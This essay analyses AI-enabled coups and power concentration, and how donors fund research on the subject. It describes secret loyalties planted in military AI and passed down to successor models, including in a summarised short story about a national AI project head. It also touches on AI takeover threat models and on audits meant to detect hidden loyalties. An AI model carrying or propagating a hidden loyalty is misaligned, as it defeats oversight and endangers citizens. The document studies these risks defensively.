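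Robot soldiers need not fear prison as a human lieutenant might, so a radio announcement claiming that a coup had succeeded would not sway them unless their designers had told them to obey whoever seemed to be in charge. Copies of one system would also tend to make the same decision. If 50 robots run identical software that has a 90 percent chance of accepting an illegal order, the chance that all 50 accept is close to 90 percent. Davidson adds that a plotter might need only a tenth of the forces to be secretly loyal if the rest were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

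### Coups and backsliding in democracies

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coups have since become less common. They rarely happen in established democracies and are more frequent in countries that combine democratic and autocratic features. Wealth also seems to protect democracies. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported in 1997 that no democracy had fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975. Chile and Uruguay, which both lost long-standing democracies in 1973, had lower incomes than this.

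This record is reassuring about human armies. American officers expect their colleagues to obey the Constitution, so an officer considering joining a coup would think it likely to fail. An automated army would have no such expectations unless its designers built in something equivalent, so the record is much weaker evidence about how safe it would be.

Elected leaders now threaten most democracies more than military officers do. Political scientists call the gradual removal of checks on a government "backsliding". Nancy Bermeo argued in 2016 that open coups had declined while elected leaders increasingly weakened the institutions that constrained them. Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg reached a similar conclusion in 2019 from data going back to 1900.

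Hugo Chávez tried both methods in Venezuela. As an army officer, he led a failed coup in 1992 and went to prison. He won the presidency in 1998, obtained a new constitution by referendum, and later filled the supreme court with his supporters. Officers who deposed him in 2002 lost control within two days. By 2020, observers widely regarded Venezuela under his successor as authoritarian.

AI could help a leader like Chávez by replacing officials who stall, including those who run elections. It would also let governments use powers they now lack the staff for. A tax agency that can investigate only one government critic in a hundred could investigate all of them, and every investigation might be legal.

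Such a leader still needs human votes to win elections, at least at first. But voters may be a weak check. In a 2020 study by Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik, only a small fraction of Americans choosing between hypothetical candidates put democratic principles ahead of party and policy. This suggests that a leader might not need superhuman powers of persuasion. On the other hand, Polish voters removed the Law and Justice party from government in 2023, after it had spent eight years extending its influence over the courts and public television. Democratic backsliding is slow enough that voters sometimes get a chance to reverse it, but AI-assisted backsliding might be faster.

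### Rules, inspections and divided control

Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to write rules against coups into their model specs, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave and are used to train it. Under these rules, AI systems would follow the law and refuse to help anyone get around a company's security or create secret loyalties. Contracts with governments would contain similar rules.

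The report recommends that no one person command enough military AI to stage a coup. One option is to keep the present chain of command, with each junior officer in charge of a small group of machines. Another is to require several officials to approve orders to a large group, and perhaps to let a court veto them. More tentatively, the report suggests banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens.

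To enforce these rules, outside teams would test whether users could get AI systems to help with a coup. Auditors would have access to a system's inner workings and training data so they could look for secret loyalties. Companies would keep records of how their staff use AI, and their security would have to guard against their own executives as well as outsiders.

The report also recommends buying military AI from several suppliers. On AXRP, Davidson suggested that one company's AI could operate a robot while another's could shut it down. If each of two suppliers has a 10 percent chance of delivering a disloyal system, and a plot needs both, the chance of success is 1 percent. But if both suppliers used the same AI to write their software, one hidden loyalty could affect both systems, and the chance would rise to about 10 percent. The report therefore recommends using suppliers that rely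 on different AI companies.

It also proposes a human-controlled remote off switch for autonomous weapons. This would help if the weapons were used in a coup, but plotters who captured the switch could disable the forces that would have defended the government.

One objection to all these measures is that a powerful leader could remove them. Davidson and his co-authors reply that a government cannot rewrite a company's terms of service alone, and that legislators and other companies would resist losing their access to information. They add that many leaders would consider a coup only if an easy opportunity arose. They also argue that everyone has an interest in preventing a seizure of power because nobody knows who will be in a position to attempt one. This last argument is weakest for the people who matter most, such as a president or the head of the leading AI company, because they already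 have a fair idea of who might be in that position.

### Should AI obey unjust laws?

Making AI follow the law is a research field of its own. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose designing AI agents to obey human laws. They fear the alternative, "AI henchmen", which *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes as systems that serve their principals whether or not the orders are legal.

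The case for requiring AI agents to follow the law is strongest in government. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, point out that lawsuits and prosecutions already do little to restrain officials, who may have legal immunity or hope for a pardon. AI agents, for their part, don't fear prison or disgrace. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them any official power.

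One technical objection is that developers train modern AI systems on data rather than writing their behavior as fixed rules. For this reason, *The Law-Following AI Framework* expresses doubt that anyone can simply design these systems never to break the law.

The law is also often unclear. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, noted that the US Constitution provides for an army and a navy but does not mention an air force. An AI that followed only the letter of the law might ground the planes, or accept a clever excuse for a coup that no human officer would take seriously. Davidson suggested that the AI could instead predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith. The good-faith condition is necessary because the judges might be part of the plot.

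Unjust laws are a harder problem, because a dictatorship's law-following AI would enforce its censorship laws. The American colonies broke the law when they left Britain, and Filan asked whether AI that always upheld the law would prevent breakaways that turn out well. Davidson conceded that even a careful version of the rule might lock in too much. He added that governments can't avoid the question, because any automated army's software will contain some answer about whom to support in a crisis.

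*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) treats legal compliance as a minimum standard, to be combined with other approaches, and considers human rights law as one answer to oppressive legislation. This approach would give an AI grounds to refuse some orders without having to invent its own morality. But someone would still have to decide when a national law violates human rights, and a plotter could try to convince the AI that the constitution itself violates them.

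Research by Koehler and Albrecht suggests that losing the kind of coup that overthrows a dictator would matter less than it seems. They studied coups that followed mass uprisings in nondemocratic countries and found that military leaders generally acted to preserve the authoritarian system. Losing soldiers who refuse to shoot protesters would be more serious, and an AI that followed a dictator's laws would not fill that role.

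The rule also does little against leaders who change the law first. Hungary's governing party used its two-thirds majority in parliament to adopt a new constitution in 2011, and a civil service that followed the law would have carried it out. The Forethought report adds a rule that government AI should not serve partisan interests. This addresses the right problem, but parties often disagree about whether a court reform is partisan.

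Even good laws can become oppressive if machines enforce them without exception. Participants in the workshop on law-following AI noted that people resent perfect enforcement of traffic laws they support, and that legislators may never have expected some laws to be enforced so strictly. A sensible design might be strict about laws against coups and more lenient about parking rules, but its designers would then have to choose which laws the AI could treat as optional.

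### Company heads, heads of state and economic drift

Hadshar, who co-wrote the coups report, covers a wider set of dangers in her profile for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. Besides deliberate seizures of power, she describes economic forces that could make a small group too rich for governments to control, and the public losing the ability to understand what is happening. The experts she consulted disagreed about which danger matters most.

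Economic drift doesn't require anyone to break the law. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagined an America where elections continue and voters choose whoever offers them the most material benefits. The voters are content because they are getting richer, but a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe.

A country could also outgrow all the others. If it began with a quarter of world output and grew by 30 percent a year while everyone else grew by 3 percent, it would produce more than 99 percent of world output after about 25 years. Hadshar calls such routes speculative, and the country would have to keep its lead for decades while competitors imitated it. Even then, the country as a whole would hold the power unless someone seized control of it from within.

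For people who worry mainly about deliberate seizures, the remedy depends on who they think is likely to attempt one. The head of an AI company already has access to its best systems, but would have to keep any disloyalty in them hidden. Davidson notes that someone might test an old copy years later with better tools. Armed forces would also use hundreds of different systems, which would be difficult to control in secret. A president would first have to obtain the AI, but could then work in the open, claiming that the army must obey its commander in chief. Davidson thinks the danger is greatest in countries that are already fairly autocratic, because their rulers have already carried out much of an executive coup.

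No one has tested these safeguards against a real attempt, so the comparison below rests on argument alone.

| Safeguard | Against a company head | Against a head of state | Against economic drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits for secret loyalties | Strong | Weak if the loyalty is open | Little effect |
| Dividing command of military AI | Weak if the systems are secretly disloyal | Strong | Little effect |
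| Government oversight of AI companies | Strong | May make a seizure easier | Depends on whom the government serves |
| Wide access to the best AI | Helps | Helps | Helps, but does not replace lost wages |
| Public ownership of AI companies | Depends on who controls the shares | May make a seizure easier | Strong while payments continue |

Hadshar warns that government officials who can inspect and direct AI companies are better placed both to prevent a chief executive's coup and to carry out their own. A single national AI project would concentrate control further. Davidson nevertheless told AXRP that a very well-designed project could be safer than the current situation, in which companies face few constraints. He would prefer several regulated companies to either.

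Hadshar cautions that detailed accounts of how to seize power could give ambitious people ideas or persuade rivals to strike first. She therefore favors work that plotters would find hard to exploit, such as audits and transparency rules. These rules could require companies to disclose what their best systems can do, who is using them, and how much computing power each use takes. A president who alone received these disclosures would gain an advantage, so companies would also have to send them to the legislature and independent auditors.

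## Three readings of what the donors are doing

Searching a military AI system for a secret loyalty is much the same work as searching it for hidden goals of its own, so it is hard to say what the donors have changed. They may have taken up political economy as a subject, or they may have found a new use for the people and methods they already had. They may also have come late to a subject that other foundations had supported for years.

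All three readings are reconstructions, because the donors and researchers who supply many of the arguments below were usually explaining a grant program or a danger, not the donors' motives. The readings can overlap, since a donor could turn toward political economy and still be late. They are worth separating because they lead to different expectations about who gets money and for what.

### A turn toward political economy

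In its 2026 call, Longview Philanthropy described a danger that comes largely from institutions, not from machines with the wrong goals. Like the coups report, it warned that AI could replace the people who might object to a ruler's orders. It also counted the slowness of human bureaucracies as a limit on what governments can do.

Suppose a ministry replaces 200 clerks with an AI system that carries out the minister's instructions perfectly. A researcher testing the system for wrong goals would find nothing to fix, but a political economist would ask who can now refuse the minister, and would worry more as the system became more reliable.

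The call's political economy area covers lower wages, mass unemployment and the intelligence curse. Longview offered to fund models of these threats, data, and designs for new taxes and ways to redistribute income. It also asked how a country could keep AI secure without nationalizing its development, because a government that took over the industry in a crisis would hold a dangerous amount of power.

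Longview told applicants to avoid "adjacent issues like AI safety or existing inequalities", which also supports this reading. A donor that saw the subject as AI safety under a new name would have had little reason to write that.

Criticism may have encouraged donors to change direction. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), scholars accused AI safety of excluding outsiders and neglecting AI's complex effects on society, and the field broadened in response. But its examples of this broadening are technical AI governance and system safety, which are not closely related to the study of states and classes.

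Longview's reason for funding political economy also weakens the case. Longview wrote that a society which handles the economic upheaval wisely "will be better placed to resist extreme concentrations of power". On that view, wages and taxes matter mainly because they affect the chance of a catastrophe.

### An extension of AI safety

Davidson and his co-authors provide much of the case for the second reading. When they released their report on coups, they described the usual account of an AI takeover and then offered a "closely analogous threat model" in which people seize power instead.

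A short story that accompanied the report shows how close the two are. In it, Nathan Reeves runs a national AI project in 2030 and replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them build a secret loyalty to him into their successors, which pass it on in turn. The armed forces buy drones and tanks that run on this software, and Reeves eventually orders combat robots to surround the White House. If the AI systems were acting for themselves instead of for Reeves, the story would need few other changes to describe an AI takeover.

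The authors also point out that audits, monitoring, openness about what AI systems can do, and security against insiders would help with both AI takeover and coups. They add that if fear of AI takeover does not persuade the world to slow AI development, fear of coups might be more convincing and achieve many of the same goals.

That remark is good evidence that they saw a tactical advantage in the subject, but it does not show that they chose it for that reason. They also consider coups about as important as AI takeover and much more neglected, and Davidson has argued that one person ruling the world might be even worse than AI ruling it.

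Readers of the report discussed coups in similar terms. One imagined that a human takeover would destroy 10 percent of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. If a successful coup ended the race to build AI and so prevented an AI takeover, the loss would be 10 percent. Without the coup, the expected loss would equal the chance of an AI takeover. On these assumptions, anyone who put that chance above 10 percent should prefer the coup.

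Another participant objected that a plotter has to trust AI to seize power while few people are checking it. Coups would therefore succeed mostly where AI was already obedient and an AI takeover was unlikely. If the chance of an AI takeover in those cases were only 5 percent, the coup would lose 10 points to gain 5. The objection is good, but both participants were still judging coups by their effect on AI takeover.

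Some assumptions behind the research on power also come from AI safety, especially the expectation that progress will accelerate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists military seizures of power and economic concentration among the risks of very rapid progress. It also compares two economies on the same growth path, one of which is one period ahead. With ordinary exponential growth, where size is e^t, the leader stays about 2.7 times as large as the other. If growth accelerates so that size is e^(t²), the leader is e^(2t+1) times as large, which is about 20 times after one period and 150 times after two. The modest head start leads to dominance only because the model assumes that growth accelerates.

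Longview's call is similar. It says that hard-to-reverse steps could occur within five years, and that the resulting regime could last for generations because AI could keep pursuing a ruler's goals after the ruler died. Short deadlines and permanent outcomes have long been common themes in AI safety. Most research on democratic decline, by contrast, deals with governments that can still lose power.

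The people involved also overlap somewhat. Forethought, which published the coups report, offered newcomers money, expert advice and introductions to funders in *Expression of interest (power concentration)*. The offer was open to people without obvious expertise and so could attract outsiders, but they would enter the subject through a small group with settled views. In its job advertisement *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, Longview Philanthropy asks for an understanding of AI safety research and of how extreme AI risks might arise. The job covers AI policy in general, so the advertisement is only weak evidence about who judged the proposals on power.

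*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes fieldwork by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues on the AI safety community's forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions. They found close networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and warned that members might come to think alike. If so, new researchers could pick up the community's assumptions without any donor requiring them to.

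The extension reading fits the work on coups much better than the rest. Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone plotting it, so an audit for secret loyalties might find nothing wrong. The main remedies for the intelligence curse include public funds, anti-corruption laws and constitutional duties. AI safety researchers did not invent these and have no special skill in designing them.

### A late arrival

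Longview acknowledged that most of its twelve areas "already have active research communities" and said it wanted to push them forward by taking continued AI progress seriously. It was claiming to bring a new assumption to the subject, not to have discovered it.

One of the older groups is the AI Now Institute, which Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded at New York University. It opened in November 2017 to study AI's social implications, according to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*. It says its main targets are commercial surveillance, the consolidation of power in very few companies and a lack of public accountability. It became independent of the university in 2022 and takes no corporate donations.

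In April 2023, ten months before the AI safety donors' first call on these subjects, AI Now published a report arguing that AI was "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) develops the argument. Around 2012, researchers learned that they could greatly improve AI by using more data and computing power. A few large companies already had both, plus the money to hire talent and the products through which to sell the results.

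New AI companies depend on large technology firms for computing power and customers. Microsoft backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backed Anthropic, so a challenger's success could also strengthen the companies it seemed to threaten. The large firms' laboratories also dominate leading research conferences, which helps them influence what other scientists study.

Employers, lenders and immigration agencies already use AI to make decisions about people who cannot opt out or easily appeal, so this account of power does not depend on a coup or a robot army. Brennan and colleagues therefore favor remedies such as breaking up monopolies, public investment and organizing by workers and communities. They also support nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI.

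The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021, a year after she left Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. DAIR works with the people AI affects as well as academics. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) describes DAIR's purpose as connecting community-driven researchers to build "grassroots knowledge and power".

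Large foundations paid for much of this. By June 2024, AI Now's donors included the Open Society Foundations, the Ford Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and the Omidyar Network, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site. Its earlier donors included the MacArthur Foundation, Microsoft Research and DeepMind, so AI Now has not always refused money from the companies it studies.

### Humanity AI

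In October 2025, ten American foundations formed a coalition called Humanity AI and committed $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation, a member, listed the others as the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, the Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, said the stakes were too high "to defer decisions to a handful of companies and leaders within them".

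The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) describes a varied group, including supporters of the arts, opponents of inequality and funders of technology. Each must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, culture, work and security. The $500 million does not measure spending on corporate power, because a program to protect illustrators from having their work copied would count toward it, as would a study of monopoly.

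Members could begin making their own grants in the fall of 2025, and a separate pooled fund started in 2026. The Mellon Foundation announced the pooled fund's first awards in May. The announced total was more than $18 million, including $10 million for a future open call. Nine organizations received $500,000 each, among them AI Now, DAIR and TechEquity, which wants to hold technology companies accountable for economic harm. Others in the group support journalism, help colleges decide how to use AI, or preserve history through art. Data & Society, a research institute, and the Digital Public Library of America received $3 million to bring communities together in libraries to discuss AI.

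Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) followed in September, inviting American nonprofits to apply by October 21 for projects on education, work or culture. It offers $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years and requires that the people most affected by AI set a project's goals. It excludes proposals that consist mainly of research. If a project uses AI models, the call gives priority to models that outsiders can download and run themselves.

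A group of warehouse workers that wanted to challenge their employer's AI surveillance could apply, but an economist who wanted only to model how automation affects tax revenue could not. Longview's call would have suited the economist. The workers would probably have struggled to get funding from Longview unless they could connect their complaint to extreme concentrations of power.

These dates complicate the claim that AI safety donors came late. The coalition formed more than a year after those donors issued their first calls, so the claim depends on earlier grants by the coalition's members and by other foundations. Dafoe's 2018 research agenda also shows that an institute supported by Open Philanthropy was already considering the subject.

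The older groups had not already answered the donors' questions, either. AI Now studies companies that gain power by selling to people, watching them and managing their work, while the intelligence curse concerns governments and companies that no longer need people. A fairer criticism is that donors could have begun with existing research on surveillance, monopoly and labor, then asked what would change if AI replaced most workers.

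### Why the two groups seldom cite each other

None of the AI safety donors appear in the announcements of Humanity AI's launch and first grants. Evidence about researchers suggests this is typical of a wider divide between AI safety and AI ethics, the field that studies discrimination and other harms from AI already in use, and who is accountable for them. AI Now and DAIR are closer to AI ethics, although their interest in corporate power extends beyond it.

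In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used an AI model to classify 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Only about 5 percent of all papers seriously engaged with the other field's ideas or combined them with their own. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's views outright.

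The researchers checked 272 of the model's classifications themselves. Their agreement with the model was moderate or worse at first. It became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final figure is not an independent test. The papers also date from before mid-2025, too early to include most work the new grants paid for.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. But they classified 51 percent of authors with at least two papers as mixed, because those authors' work contained keywords from both fields. The divide looks real, but less complete than one would conclude from the collaboration figure alone.

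One reason for the divide is a disagreement about priorities. Critics of AI safety argue that concern about speculative catastrophes takes money and attention away from people whom AI already harms, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument. Engineers, in turn, complain that demands for justice are often too vague to build into a system. Someone who thinks a rival field is a distraction, or that its demands are impossible to put into practice, has little reason to read its papers.

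Another reason is that AI Now thinks warnings about catastrophe help the industry. Brennan and colleagues argue that such warnings make AI seem all-powerful, encourage people to adopt it, and reduce the policy debate to whether AI should speed up or slow down. On this view, citing the warnings approvingly would add to the problem. The donors' own investments in AI companies may also make critics of those companies wary.

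The two groups have also disagreed about what AI can do. In 2025, Brennan and colleagues called the industry a bubble and doubted that its methods would lead to human-level AI. Progress since then has made those doubts much less persuasive. Longview asked applicants to plan for systems that might surpass the best experts at almost all mental work. Brennan and colleagues did agree with the donors that if companies achieved human-level AI, power would become even more concentrated in the same hands.

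Institutions also keep the groups apart. Roytburg and Miller point to separate conferences, university departments and funding sources. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that funding may be one of the main causes of the hostility, but they did not study it.

Some researchers do read both literatures. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) cites political economists and AI safety researchers together on the dangers of concentrated power, and proposes a remedy from labor relations. Such work shows that the subject itself doesn't prevent the two groups from using each other's research.

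### What each reading predicts

| | Turn | Extension | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of money | Research on power takes a growing share of the donors' AI budgets, and much of it goes to political economy | The share stays small, and much of it pays for technical safeguards | The sums are small beside what other foundations already spend on related work |
| Disciplines used | Political scientists, sociologists and economists lead projects and choose the questions | AI safety researchers lead, and take examples from history and social science | Social scientists have already studied many of the questions, but the new papers seldom cite them |
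| Conditions on grants | Donors allow slow, open-ended studies of institutions, including AI companies | Donors want quick results and a clear link to catastrophe | Donors exclude existing harms, so established groups find it hard to qualify |

The amount a donor spends on research about power can mislead unless it is compared with the donor's whole AI budget. Suppose a donor raises its grants on power from $1 million to $5 million while its total AI spending grows from $100 million to $500 million. The subject receives five times as much money, but its share is still 1 percent. If the total had stayed at $100 million, the donor would have had to cut $4 million from something else, which would be better evidence of a shift toward the subject.

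A lack of citations to social science would fit both the extension and late-arrival readings, so it matters which work is missing. A paper on robot armies can reasonably leave out AI Now's research on cloud computing, but a paper on workplace surveillance that left out years of research on the subject would support the late-arrival reading.

Grant conditions also need careful interpretation. A demand for quick results fits the extension reading, but Humanity AI also prefers action to research, so impatience is not unique to AI safety donors. Longview's exclusion of existing inequalities is stronger evidence for the extension reading, because it rules out much of what sociologists and labor researchers study. However, Longview also excludes AI safety, which suggests a turn.

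The right reading may differ by donor. Longview wrote its own list of priorities, so its call is fairly direct evidence of what it wanted. Grants made through the S-Process are weaker evidence of what Tallinn wanted.

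## How much money has gone to this work since 2024

In 2024 and 2025, AI safety donors announced about $2 million to $6 million for work on AI and political power. The money came from the Future of Life Institute and from Jaan Tallinn, who acted on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations.

| Round | Lower count | Higher count |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2024 | $1.00 million | $4.00 million |
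| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024 | $0.06 million | $0.35 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $0.81 million | $1.63 million |
| Total | $1.87 million | $5.98 million |

The lower count assumes the Future of Life Institute spent the least it expected to, and includes only Tallinn's grants to ACS Research and Forethought. The higher count assumes the Institute spent its full budget, and adds four groups that work on institutions more generally. Neither count includes Coefficient Giving, which does not report a separate total for the subject.

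Even the higher total is small by these donors' standards. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they have the wrong goals, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*), which is six times the higher total.

### The Future of Life Institute's awards

The Future of Life Institute offered up to $4 million in its 2024 call and expected to give each project between $100,000 and $500,000. It chose thirteen projects but gives no amount for any of them. If it stayed within its budget, the average grant was at most about $308,000.

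Projects could last up to three years. The Institute's full $4 million would come to about $1.3 million a year for all recipients combined if spread evenly over that time. The Institute approves money one year at a time, even for longer projects, so the final sums may differ from the original plans.

Nine of the thirteen projects fall into three groups.

| Type | Recipient or project | What the money pays for |
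|---|---|---|
| Law and politics | Index of AI and authoritarianism | Measuring how AI helps concentrate power under every kind of government, including mature democracies |
| Law and politics | Review of mass surveillance | Comparing laws and programs, with help from research on terrorism and emergency powers |
| Law and politics | Institute for Security and Technology, with the Institute for Law & AI | Working out when American agencies should consider national security in antitrust cases about AI |
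| Law and politics | Formation Research | Forecasting how likely it is that power structures become permanent, and testing AI systems for that risk |
| Technology | Center for AI Safety | A further call for proposals on safeguards for openly released models |
| Technology | Mila, a Canadian AI institute | Simulations that test defenses against AI manipulation, for example on social media before an election |
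| Technology | OpenMined | A prototype that lets publishers keep control of their data and charge AI companies for each query |
| Journalism | Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | Articles on how AI developers gain influence in politics, the media and the military |
| Journalism | CalMatters and The Markup | Investigations, and tools that track AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions |

None of the nine projects is mainly about wages, taxes or public services, although the Institute's list of possible topics included income redistribution and what people could still decide for themselves once their labor had no value. Perhaps few good applicants proposed such work, or perhaps some of the other four projects cover it.

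Two of the projects could still help answer questions about political economy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies will use their profits from AI to change the laws that restrain them, and records of lobbying and campaign contributions would help test this. OpenMined's prototype would give publishers something like the leverage workers have, because publishers could withhold data that AI companies need.

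### Three ways to count Tallinn's 2025 grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in grants in 2025. Between 2 and 45 percent of that went to research on power, depending on which grants are classed as such research.

| What to count | Amount | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|
| All applications flagged for freedom or fairness | $15.42 million | 45 percent |
| ACS Research, Forethought and four groups that work on institutions | $1.63 million | 4.8 percent |
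| ACS Research and Forethought only | $0.81 million | 2.4 percent |

The 45 percent figure comes from a box on the application form, where applicants could flag their project for the Freedom Track, the Fairness Track or both. Each track had its own three recommenders. Flagging had no downside and might win a project more attention, but it revealed little about the project's subject. Of the $15.42 million, $10.71 million went to applicants who flagged both tracks, $3.6 million to those who flagged only fairness, and $1.11 million to those who flagged only freedom.

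The Freedom Track's name only loosely matched what it funded. Its largest recommendation was $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to stop companies from building AI that surpasses people because it expects such AI to kill everyone. MIRI received more than twice as much from the track as ACS Research did, and almost as much as all six groups in the middle row of the table received from the entire round. The track's recommenders also assigned $213,000 to the Vitalism Charity Project, which wants to defeat aging.

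The track's total of $13.99 million includes money for MIRI's campaign against extinction, so it overstates spending on political power. A recommender could reasonably count that campaign as work on freedom, because extinction would end everyone's freedom.

The 4.8 percent figure depends on how much of the grants to four groups is counted. The AI & Democracy Foundation works on democratic ways to govern AI, and the Effective Institutions Project advises on how to improve powerful institutions. The Plurality Institute studies technology that helps people cooperate across social divides. The Meaning Alignment Institute tries to design AI and institutions around what people value. All four deal with institutions, but none works only on the risk that AI could deprive people of power, so counting their grants in full probably overstates the total.

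The specialized tracks did matter to these groups, despite the misleading label.

| Recommenders | Total they recommended | Amount for the six groups | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $14.97 million | $105,000 | 0.7 percent |
| Freedom Track | $13.99 million | $1,184,000 | 8.5 percent |
| Fairness Track | $1.80 million | $328,000 | 18 percent |
| Simulated average recommender | $3.58 million | $14,000 | 0.4 percent |

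The Freedom and Fairness recommenders supplied 93 percent of the six groups' money. Without those two tracks, the groups might have received very little, although the Main Track's recommenders may have held back because others had already met the need. The Fairness Track gave these groups a larger share of its money than any other track did, but it was the only track to spend less than planned. The fund had expected the Fairness and Freedom Tracks to recommend between $2 million and $4 million each, and the Freedom Track recommended more than $12 million.

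Some of the money depended on how much the groups raised from other donors. Of the $706,000 for ACS Research, $306,000 was a matching pledge. Tallinn would add $1.50 to every dollar the group raised elsewhere by the end of 2025, so it had to raise $204,000 to collect the full pledge. Nearly all of the Effective Institutions Project's $378,000 was a pledge that paid only 25 cents per dollar, so it needed about $1.4 million from other donors by the end of March 2026. Applicants chose their own matching rates, and the fund's software favored those who accepted pledges.

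If neither group raised anything, the six would receive a total of $967,000, or 3.9 percent of the money in the round that did not depend on matching.

### How the grants changed from 2024

The same six groups received much less a year earlier, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

| Group | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ACS Research | $64,000 | $706,000 |
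| Forethought | None | $103,000 |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | None | $195,000 |
| Effective Institutions Project | $145,000 | $378,000 |
| Plurality Institute | None | $100,000 |
| Meaning Alignment Institute | $145,000 | $149,000 |
| Total | $354,000 | $1,631,000 |
| Share of the round | 1.9 percent | 4.8 percent |

The round grew by about 80 percent, while the six groups' funding more than quadrupled. This is the best available evidence that one of the donors has shifted its funding toward the subject. But half of the increase went to ACS Research, and almost all of that came from the Freedom Track, so a few people could have produced most of the change.

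The Freedom Track's recommenders assigned ACS Research $12,000 in 2024 and $689,000 in 2025. Two of the three recommenders, Nell Watson and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, served in both years, and the third was anonymous each time. Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment* between the two rounds, and Mowshowitz has argued that such disempowerment is the default outcome. The paper may well have persuaded the recommenders, but ACS Research was not the only group whose funding rose sharply. The track's total more than quadrupled, and its support for MIRI rose from $54,000 to $1.56 million.

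The Fairness Track's total fell from $2.26 million to $1.80 million. In 2024, its recommenders assigned $365,000 to the work of Emma Pierson at Berkeley, who uses machine learning to study inequality and health, and $326,000 to Brown University's AI Governance Lab. Through these grants, an AI safety donor paid for research close to AI ethics. Two of the three Fairness recommenders in 2025 were Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later published the study of how rarely the two fields cite each other.

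The six groups' gains did not come in a record year for Tallinn's giving. The round totals in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to about $42 million for 2023, including $9.6 million that another program had organized, and about $24 million for 2024. The fund expected to distribute about $35 million for 2025.

The 2024 figure includes $4.1 million that Tallinn gave in a separate round for hardware that could let outsiders see how companies use their AI chips. That is more than twice what the six groups received in 2025.

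The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. The Freedom and Fairness Tracks and three new rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, would each get $2 million to $4 million. The fund expected to announce the main results in September, but no list of results had appeared by early December. The planned budgets are a poor guide to the actual grants, because the Freedom Track far exceeded its budget in 2025.

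### Longview's twelve areas

Longview Philanthropy's call could produce the largest sum yet for this subject, though Longview did not state a total budget. It expected typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months, with larger renewals for projects that succeeded. It also listed the areas it wanted to fund, which it said were in no order of priority.

| Area | Examples of work Longview would fund |
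|---|---|
| 1. Foundational research | Studies of how power could become concentrated, and designs for institutions that would keep control divided |
| 2. Situation monitoring | Use of public information to track how governments deal with AI companies, including agreements they keep secret |
| 3. AI integrity and secret loyalties | Digital fingerprints of AI models that an independent registry can check, and logs of training data |
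| 4. Company policies | Limits on which systems AI companies supply to governments, and on what conditions |
| 5. Law-following AI | Guidance for an AI that receives an order it expects a court to strike down |
| 6. Oversight of AI in government | Rules that require agencies to keep AI chat logs, and tools for legislators and inspectors |
| 7. Autonomous weapons | Chains of command that do not give one person too much control |
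| 8. Mass surveillance | Model laws, and disclosure of the data that governments buy from brokers |
| 9. Political economy | Models and data on wages, revenue and unemployment, and designs for taxes and redistribution |
| 10. AI tools for citizens | Tools for public debate, and AI systems that faithfully represent their users |
| 11. Computing power in democracies | Research on where data centers are and how their location affects power |
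| 12. Field-building | Training, mentoring, conferences, books and podcasts |

Half of the areas, numbers 3 to 8, are mainly about how companies and governments control or use AI systems. Only number 9 is mainly about wages, taxes and public revenue. If Longview divided its money equally among the areas, political economy would get about 8 percent. It could get more, because the call also includes institutional economics under foundational research, or nothing, if the best applications were about secret loyalties.

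A second track funds people who want to move into the field, typically for about three months. Longview said it would like to support, for example, an economist who wanted to study AI's effects on jobs, taxation and redistribution, or a professor who needed time away from teaching. These grants could bring in new researchers but are too short to pay for much research.

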